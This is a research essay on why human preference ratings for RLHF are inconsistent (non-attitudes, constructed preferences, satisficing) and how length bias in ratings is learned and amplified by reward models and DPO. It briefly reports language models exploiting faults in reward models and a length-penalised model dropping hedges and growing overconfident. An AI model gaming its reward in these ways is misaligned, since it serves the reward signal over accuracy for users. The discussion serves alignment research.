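Taste matters most when a prompt has no single right answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a prompt asking for the best season. A rater who loves autumn will pick the response that recommends it, however much they are paid. For this project, three people sorted 150 comparisons from six datasets and judged that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers. But even a rater with a sincere preference can change their choice after reading more closely. Someone who likes long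 answers for their extra information may reject one that turns out to repeat itself.

In 26 of the 150 comparisons, the two responses were paraphrases of each other, such as "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". Few people would prefer one of these to the other, even after rereading them. A rater with no preference who still has to choose is reporting what survey researchers call a non-attitude.

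In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they had given to the same questions months earlier, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). He concluded that many of them had no real opinion. Careless answers would also produce a weak relationship, so this finding alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

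The share of raters who choose the longer response can stay the same even if individual raters change their choices. Suppose 70% choose it at both low and high pay. The same 70% may choose it every time because they have fixed tastes, or raters may have no opinions and each have a 70% chance of choosing it on each occasion. Researchers could find out by giving the same raters the same comparison again. Everyone would repeat their choice if tastes were fixed, but only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) would if raters had no opinions.

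### Preferences made on the spot

People may also form a real preference only when asked for one. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. Ghafouri and colleagues mention experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher score when rating each separately. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing.

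This explanation overlaps with low effort. Suppose a rater thinks of some considerations, each favouring response A or B, and goes with the majority. Suppose also that 60% of the considerations that come to mind favour A if the guidelines list correctness first, and 40% if they list tone first. The table shows what happens as the rater thinks of more considerations, assuming each comes to mind independently.

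| Considerations | Chooses A, correctness first | Chooses A, tone first | Repeats a choice under the same guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |

More thought makes the rater more consistent, as we would expect if low effort were the problem. But it also widens the gap between the two versions of the guidelines from 20 percentage points to 69, because the rater relies more on a biased selection of considerations. The gap should instead shrink with effort if hasty raters merely react to whatever the guidelines mention first and careful ones consider everything. Researchers could therefore learn more by varying pay and wording together than by varying either alone. A shrinking gap would still be ambiguous, because careful raters might notice the effect of the wording and correct for it.

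Raters with firm preferences can also interpret the question differently. Asked which response is more helpful, one rater may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for advice the user can act on. Each may choose consistently, so repeating the comparisons wouldn't reveal that their interpretations differ. Higher pay could increase disagreement if raters who had all relied on length began to apply their own ideas of helpfulness.

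### Defending a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses. After half of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed only the response they had chosen. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that said they had selected it as the better one.

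Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One question asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the response that explained the connection with the planet Venus, but was then shown the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised that response for being specific and accurate.

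Wu interprets the results as evidence that people construct preferences during the task. Length can't be the main reason people missed the swaps, since no response had more than 500 characters and most people could read both in under a minute. But low effort could also explain the results, because people who had skimmed both responses would have missed the swaps too, and Wu didn't vary pay or time.

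Participants who forgot a choice may also still have had a reason for it. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many pairs may have been close, and people may not remember which of two similar texts they slightly preferred. Some participants who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response wasn't the one they had selected, so criticizing the response didn't count on its own.

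Repeating the experiment with a bonus for participants who spot errors in the record of their choices would be more informative. If the share of missed swaps fell from 91% to 50%, low effort or poor attention would explain much of the original result.

### The same rater and the same text

Ghafouri and colleagues place raters' answers on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about the rater's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, and neither do answers distorted by faulty measurement, such as when the rater misunderstood the scale. Constructed preferences reveal something about what the rater was weighing at the time, though the rater might decide differently in another context. Genuine preferences reveal the most, even if some are not fully formed.

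The researchers propose classifying answers by checking whether raters are consistent over time, across rewordings that keep the meaning, across changes in order, and across items that involve the same value. They associate changes over time with non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording with constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order with satisficing. They tested the effects of time and wording, but not order.

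They used two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms 100 people scored how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Scores are less direct evidence of how raters compare responses, because a rater who becomes more generous may score everything higher without changing which response they prefer.

In PRISM, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%. With a wider pool of pairs, the figure was 55%. But similar prompts can have different responses, which may deserve different scores. Of the 136 pairs, only 65 had practically identical prompts and responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

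Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 cases by hand. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement problems and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

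Ghafouri and colleagues based their classification largely on the content, so they can't rule out low effort. One person scored a chatbot reply that merely repeated the user's question at 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and the researchers concluded that the person probably hadn't read the reply when scoring it 47. The person who scored the greeting may not have been paying attention either. The researchers also classified only inconsistent cases, so they can't tell how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

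### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues report that three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made essentially the same request in different words. The table shows each version's average harm score and how often a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Subject of the prompts | First version | Second version | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
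| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts at 100 and 0. Raters who clicked at random would give scores more than 30 points apart about 49% of the time. The rate for Goldman Sachs was 5%, which suggests that at most about a tenth of the raters were clicking at random throughout. They would account for only about five percentage points of the 22% and 24% rates for the technical prompts, so something about those prompts must also matter.

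Satisficing could be the reason, if the technical prompts took more effort to judge. Or raters may not have known enough about reactors to recognise that the prompts were alike. The wording probably affected the reactor scores, since the average fell by 15 points from one version to the other. For the security prompts, the averages were almost equal, so increases and decreases must have cancelled out. These comparisons depend on one researcher's judgment that the prompts were equivalent.

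Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their results, because inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently, and because it varies with wording and content. This is good evidence against random clicking by a careless minority. But someone who satisfices may pass an attention check, judge an easy prompt well and then skim a hard one. The study didn't compare different levels of effort, so it can't show whether the inconsistency comes from low effort or from the absence of an opinion.

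### What happens without inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each rater's harm scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this variance by the average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme vary about as much as randomly chosen ones, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

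The measure has a serious flaw, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a careful rater reads five prompts about cruelty to animals, from mild to graphic, and scores them 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The variance of these scores is 450. If random groups of this rater's scores also have an average variance of 450, the ratio is 1 and the rater looks inconsistent. Another rater sees the word "cat" each time and enters 90 without reading further. This rater looks consistent, because their variance within the theme is zero. Removing raters who look inconsistent could therefore remove some careful people and keep some who satisfice.

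The paper's summary states that removing the most inconsistent raters moves average harm scores by more than 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the detailed results support smaller effects. The 13-point figure comes from splitting raters at the median on the inconsistency measure: the more consistent half gave harm scores that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. If the two halves are the same size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

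Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The total of 28 would be close to the published 18.6% if the dataset has about 150 prompts. If that figure does combine the two, removing inconsistent raters reversed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the raters would also reverse some close verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many.

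They also looked for traits that predict inconsistency. Among 97 raters, the estimated effect of education was close to zero, whereas Krosnick's theory predicts less satisficing among more educated people. Inconsistency varied more between themes than between people. This seems to count against the idea that a few lazy raters cause most of it, but themes may differ only because some contain a wider range of prompts.

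### Low effort compared with what?

We can't identify satisficing without knowing what a full-effort answer would be. For a factual question, that is the answer the evidence best supports. It is less obvious when the question is which response a rater likes better.

The standard depends on what raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three possible roles. In one, extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their judgments as a rough cut-off when choosing raters.

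In the evidence role, raters help designers find out something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive.

In the authority role, a choice counts because of who made it, like a vote in a legislature. Coyne doesn't think an individual rater has this authority, but a random or representative group might, if the developers agree to treat its choices as more than advice.

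Suppose a rater spends ten seconds on the two responses about a damp cellar wall and picks the friendlier one. We would judge this choice differently under each role.

| Role | What the rater should do | Is a quick personal reaction enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Choose as the designers would | Only if the designers want first impressions |
| Evidence about facts | Find out which advice is correct | No, unless an error is obvious |
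| Evidence about users' tastes | React as users would | Yes, if users also read quickly |
| Authority | Reach a view of their own | Possibly, if the rater has understood the choice |

If developers want to know what users will like at first sight, a rater who spends twelve minutes checking every claim may be a worse guide than one who skims. But a quick reaction to the tone is poor evidence of what users will think after trying the advice on a damp wall. Raters' authority doesn't excuse every shortcut either. Coyne thinks that their discretion has limits and that a judgment about harm must at least be a reasonable view of harmfulness. A rater who clicks without reading doesn't meet that standard because they haven't formed a view.

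HelpSteer3 gives raters written definitions, so its ratings resemble judgments about what those definitions cover. Community Alignment asks raters for their personal opinions, which fits treating the ratings as evidence about tastes or authority. A quick personal reaction is therefore a clearer failure in HelpSteer3. But Community Alignment also asks raters to read carefully, so first impressions are evidently not enough there either.

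Many instructions don't make the rater's role clear. OpenAI asked raters to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. Raters who were paid more still wouldn't know which standard to use. Coyne recommends having raters judge different qualities separately, since designers may reasonably set the style themselves but need evidence about factual accuracy.

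If employers want raters' own tastes, removing raters who disagree with the designers' answers to gold questions discards some of the opinions the employers are paying for. The best standard may then be what the same rater would choose after reading both responses in full. This works for a rater with settled tastes, but one with no opinion may not choose consistently even after a full reading, and one who constructs preferences may choose differently depending on the context.

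### What existing data can separate

Fixed tastes can't explain all the choices. Raters who repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68% of the time, and some people in PRISM gave very different scores to identical responses. Different interpretations of "helpful" can explain why two raters disagree, but they can explain why one rater changes a choice only if that rater's interpretation varies from day to day.

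We can't tell from the same data how much of the instability comes from each of low effort, missing opinions and preferences formed on the spot, because none of these studies varied effort while holding the comparisons constant. The proofreading experiments did vary pay, but every misspelling was a definite error, whereas many preference comparisons have no correct choice for an employer to reward.

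Researchers could avoid this problem by paying raters to read the responses instead. After each choice, they could ask about randomly selected passages from both responses and pay a bonus for correct answers. The bonus would give raters a reason to read everything without hinting at which response to prefer. Each rater would judge some pairs twice with the bonus and other pairs twice without it.

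Suppose the bonus raised the share of repeated choices from 68% to 80%. If raters either choose at random or always repeat their choice, the share of pairs on which they choose at random would fall from 64% to 40%. Low effort could account for the drop of 24 percentage points, but the remaining 40% would need another explanation, such as missing opinions or a bonus too small to make everyone read.

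Consistency alone could be misleading, though, because a rater who stops judging by length and starts reading may become less consistent if some pairs are close in quality. The researchers would also have to check how often raters chose the longer response. If raters still favoured it after showing that they knew what both responses said, a sincere preference for longer responses would be a better explanation than low effort.

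## Does satisficing add noise or bias, and would agreement reveal it?

A reading bonus could show how often raters save effort, but the damage to the training data also depends on which shortcut they take. Choosing at random makes the better response's lead look smaller than it is, but if raters all follow the same cue, such as length, the worse response can win.

### Random choices and shared cues

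Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful raters pick the better response 80% of the time and that 30% of raters satisfice. If the satisficers choose at random, the better response gets 71% of the votes (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). If they always choose the longer response, the better one gets 86% of the votes when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter.

The next table converts these shares into the score gaps a reward model would learn under the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that the better response wins.

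| Raters | Better response's share of votes | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| All careful | 80% | 1.39 |
| 30% choose at random | 71% | 0.90 |
| 30% choose the longer response, and it is better | 86% | 1.82 |
| 30% choose the longer response, and it is worse | 56% | 0.24 |

Random guessing doesn't change which response gets more votes on average. If careful raters pick the better response 80% of the time, it still gets 53% of the votes when 90% of raters guess. But if more than 37.5% of raters simply pick the longer response, a better response that is shorter gets less than half the votes, and the reward model learns to score it below the worse one.

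Random choices still do harm, because they shrink the largest leads most. Suppose one response contains a dangerous error that 99% of careful raters would reject. If 30% of raters guess, the sound response wins only 84% of the votes, and its lead falls from 4.60 to 1.68. Guessing reduces that lead from more than three times the lead in the ordinary pair above to less than twice.

Employers can reduce random error by collecting more votes on each pair. If 30% of raters guess, a majority of three picks the better response 80% of the time, as often as one careful rater does. The table shows how often a majority picks the better response when it is the shorter one, assuming independent votes.

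| Satisficers | One vote | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, choosing at random | 71% | 85% | 99% |
| 30%, choosing the longer response | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| 50%, choosing at random | 65% | 76% | 94% |
| 50%, choosing the longer response | 40% | 32% | 15% |

In the last row, extra raters make the result worse, because a larger sample reflects the majority's mistake more reliably. Below the 37.5% threshold, extra raters make a majority vote more accurate, but they don't restore the score gap. Even with unlimited votes, the reward model would learn a gap of 0.24 instead of 1.39.

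### When agreement rises as accuracy falls

Now suppose the better response is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. The table shows how often raters are right and how often two of them agree.

| Share who satisfice | Accuracy, random choice | Agreement, random choice | Accuracy, longer response | Agreement, longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 68.0% | 80% | 68.0% |
| 10% | 77% | 64.6% | 79% | 67.2% |
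| 30% | 71% | 58.8% | 77% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 65% | 54.5% | 75% | 73.0% |
| 100% | 50% | 50.0% | 70% | 100.0% |

If satisficers guess, agreement falls along with accuracy, so an employer who tracks agreement would notice a problem. If they judge by length instead, agreement barely changes until about a third of raters do so, and then it rises. Correcting agreement for chance doesn't reveal the problem. If the employer shuffles the order of the responses, Cohen's kappa is 0.36 when all raters are careful and 0.37 when 30% judge by length.

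Average accuracy also understates the bias. Raters who go by length lower it by only three percentage points, since the longer response is usually better. But on pairs where the shorter response is better, accuracy drops from 80% to 56%.

Some employers keep only the pairs on which raters agree. When 30% of raters go by length, keeping only the pairs on which two raters agree raises accuracy from 77% to 89%. However, the longer response wins 84% of the remaining pairs, although it is better in only 70% of all pairs, because the filter removes many of the pairs on which careful raters chose the shorter response. Filtering out inconsistent raters does not remove those who always follow one cue, such as length.

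Gold questions could reveal the bias if the employer chose enough pairs in which the shorter response is better and reported accuracy on them separately.

### Why lazy answers can look reliable

Survey researchers have a related problem. They often measure an attitude with several questions and treat it as a good sign if people answer them consistently. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of questions k and, if the questions vary equally, on their average correlation r:

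alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The same amount of satisficing can make a questionnaire look more or less reliable, depending on how respondents satisfice. Suppose five questions have an average correlation of 0.3 among careful respondents, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.68. If 30% of respondents each repeat one answer for all five questions, and their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's, the correlation rises to 0.51 and alpha to 0.84. If that 30% answer at random instead, the correlation falls to 0.21 and alpha to 0.57.

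In *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* (2016), Hamby and Taylor experimented with easier and harder questionnaire formats to test the prediction that satisficing inflates such statistics. The participants were university students and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, half of whom had college degrees. Difficulty and motivation predicted satisficing. The researchers expected ability to predict it too, but their summary of the results lists no such effect.

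They then compared satisficing in the first part of the study with the quality of the data in the second. More satisficing went with higher internal consistency, as measured by alpha, and better convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same thing were more closely related. But discriminant validity was worse, because measures of different things were also too closely related. A researcher who checked only the first two statistics would have concluded that satisficing had improved the data.

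Hamby and Taylor measured satisficing and data quality in different parts of the study, so the link between them can't come merely from counting the same answers twice. However, they randomly assigned the formats, not satisficing, so people who satisficed may have also differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Barge and Gehlbach's earlier study, *Using the Theory of Satisficing to Evaluate the Quality of Survey Data* (2012), gives an idea of how large the inflation can be. They analysed answers from 20,952 students in Lithuania and 755 at a selective American university. They scored each student on four behaviours: quitting early, skipping questions, rushing and giving identical answers to a set of questions. They then compared students who did none of these with the quarter of satisficers with the highest scores.

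On a 17-question scale in the Lithuanian survey, alpha was 0.901 among students who showed no satisficing and 0.974 among the strongest satisficers. The latter figure fell to 0.921 when Barge and Gehlbach removed students who had given 17 identical answers, so most of the rise came from identical answers. In the American survey, satisfaction with one's main subject had almost no correlation with growth in interpersonal skills among non-satisficers (−0.06), but the correlation was 0.42 among the strongest satisficers.

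Only stronger satisficing went with higher alphas. Mild satisficers tended to have lower alphas than students who didn't satisfice. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) also warns, in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), that careless answers can lower alpha.

Survey satisficers also seem to produce noise and bias. In the Lithuanian survey, 2.4% of students who showed no satisficing reported the highest possible average grade, compared with 76% of the strongest satisficers. Random clicking would have spread the answers over all the options, so many of the strongest satisficers probably took the same shortcut.

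In *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response*, Atkeson and Adams found an effect closer to noise than to bias in a 2012 American election survey. They classed respondents as satisficers if they gave identical answers to five questions about ideology. Satisficers and other respondents gave similar answers about their own views on abortion. But when interviewers asked for Barack Obama's view, 46% of satisficers chose the most permissive of four options, compared with 66% of the others. For his opponent, Mitt Romney, 17% of satisficers chose that option, compared with 7% of the others. In both cases satisficers were closer to the 25% that random choice would produce, although people who didn't know the candidates' positions would also have had to guess.

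### From scales to pairs

Hamby and Taylor's result applies only partly to preference comparisons, because alpha and agreement measure different kinds of consistency. Alpha rises when each person repeats an answer, even if one person ticks "2" throughout and another ticks "4". Two raters agree only if they choose the same response from a pair. They would never agree if one consistently chose the longer response and the other the shorter.

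Agreement therefore rises only if many raters follow the same cue in the same direction. Raters who always pick the longer response raise agreement, but raters who always pick the response on the left don't if the employer shuffles the order separately for each rater.

The survey result applies more directly where raters score several qualities, as in HelpSteer3. Like a survey respondent who gives identical answers, a rater who gives a response the same score for correctness and clarity makes the two qualities look closely related. An employer might wrongly conclude that clear responses are usually correct. For a single choice between two responses, Hamby and Taylor's result supports the general warning that consistency can increase as care decreases, but it doesn't show by how much.

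### Do models learn the cue?

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested whether language models pick up preferences that raters share. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with each response's score based on how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began.

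The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 30,847 judgments by 227 people, with four people judging each pair. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. After DPO, a small model's average response grew from 289 tokens to 385, and a larger model's from 310 to 378.

The 73% almost exactly matches the illustration, in which the longer response gets 73% of votes when 30% of raters choose by length. But it would also fit a workforce with no satisficers if careful raters were right 80% of the time and the longer response was better in 88% of pairs, so we can't tell from this figure how many raters satisficed.

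In a second experiment, Ferrara and colleagues created the bias themselves, so they knew what it was. They added a signature to every response and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured certain names. When two responses differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans, the simulated raters chose the one with the Black-associated name about 67% of the time. The language model's use of such names rose from about half the time to 99% after DPO.

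Training can amplify a preference like this because it aims for high scores, not for the same mix of responses that raters chose. In the standard theory, if one response scores c points higher than another, training multiplies its odds by

e^(c/β)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two kinds of response are equally good except that one is longer. With 30% of raters going by length, the longer kind wins 65% of votes, a lead of 0.62 points. If β is 0.2, the odds of a long response rise by a factor of 22, so a model that wrote long responses half the time would end up writing them 96% of the time. Real training may stop before it reaches this point.

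Separate reward models also respond to length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and the scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. The training data contained no explicit preference for length, so the paper attributes the correlation to the training method's tendency to learn simple patterns. A reward model can therefore favour long responses even if its raters were not careless.

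The human preference for longer responses may also be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average than those they rejected. But people could still strongly prefer the longer response in some pairs, and training can amplify even a weak preference.

Newer reward models sometimes err towards short responses instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model tested. Those trained on data selected to remove the preference for long responses could favour short wrong answers over correct ones.

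### What length correction can and can't remove

One way to correct for length is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. Another, used by a method called ODIN, is to split the reward model's score into a quality part and a length part and discard the length part. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN and cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues on combining several reward models. Combining them made language models exploit faults in the reward less but did not stop it entirely, because the reward models often shared the same errors. Adding more raters who follow the same cue has the same limit.

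Corrections often leave much of the bias in place. The best method in the 2025 comparison lowered the correlation between length and score only from 0.533 to 0.468.

Length penalties can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with penalties of zero, four and eight points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without a penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging adds length, so the penalty trained the model to stop hedging.

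Lamparth and colleagues also show that a correction can pass the usual check and still fail. They tested a published method that adjusts the scores of a finished reward model for length. When they pooled responses to different prompts, the method lowered the average correlation between length and score across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now gave longer responses lower scores. Training depends on differences in score between responses to the same prompt. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

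Ferrara and colleagues' own method adds a term for bias to the formula. In a comparison between a long and a short response, the probability of choosing the long one becomes

P(long preferred to short) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(long) − s(short) + θ)))

Here θ is the rater's bias toward length. Training estimates θ along with the scores, so the language model doesn't have to account for all of the raters' preference for long responses. Estimating θ removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added to MultiPref responses. A fixed length penalty removed 77% to 89% of it, but the trained model then favored shorter responses too strongly.

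No correction can separate satisficing from sincere taste using votes alone, because raising every rater's θ by 0.5 and lowering every long response's score by 0.5 leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged. The votes can show that one rater favours length more than another, but not how much of their shared preference for length is bias. Suppose long responses win 65% of votes against equally informative short ones. That lead of 0.62 points may come from 30% of raters picking the longer response without reading, or from careful raters who like a fuller explanation. A correction that removes the whole lead also removes any sincere preference for length.

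Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative, meaning that developers must decide what the model should value. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. For satisficing, an employer could instead use judgments from raters who get the reading bonus. Suppose a random group of raters gets the bonus and chooses the longer response 55% of the time, while the rest choose it 65% of the time. The longer response leads by 0.20 points in the bonus group and 0.62 points among the rest, so the employer would remove only the difference of 0.42.
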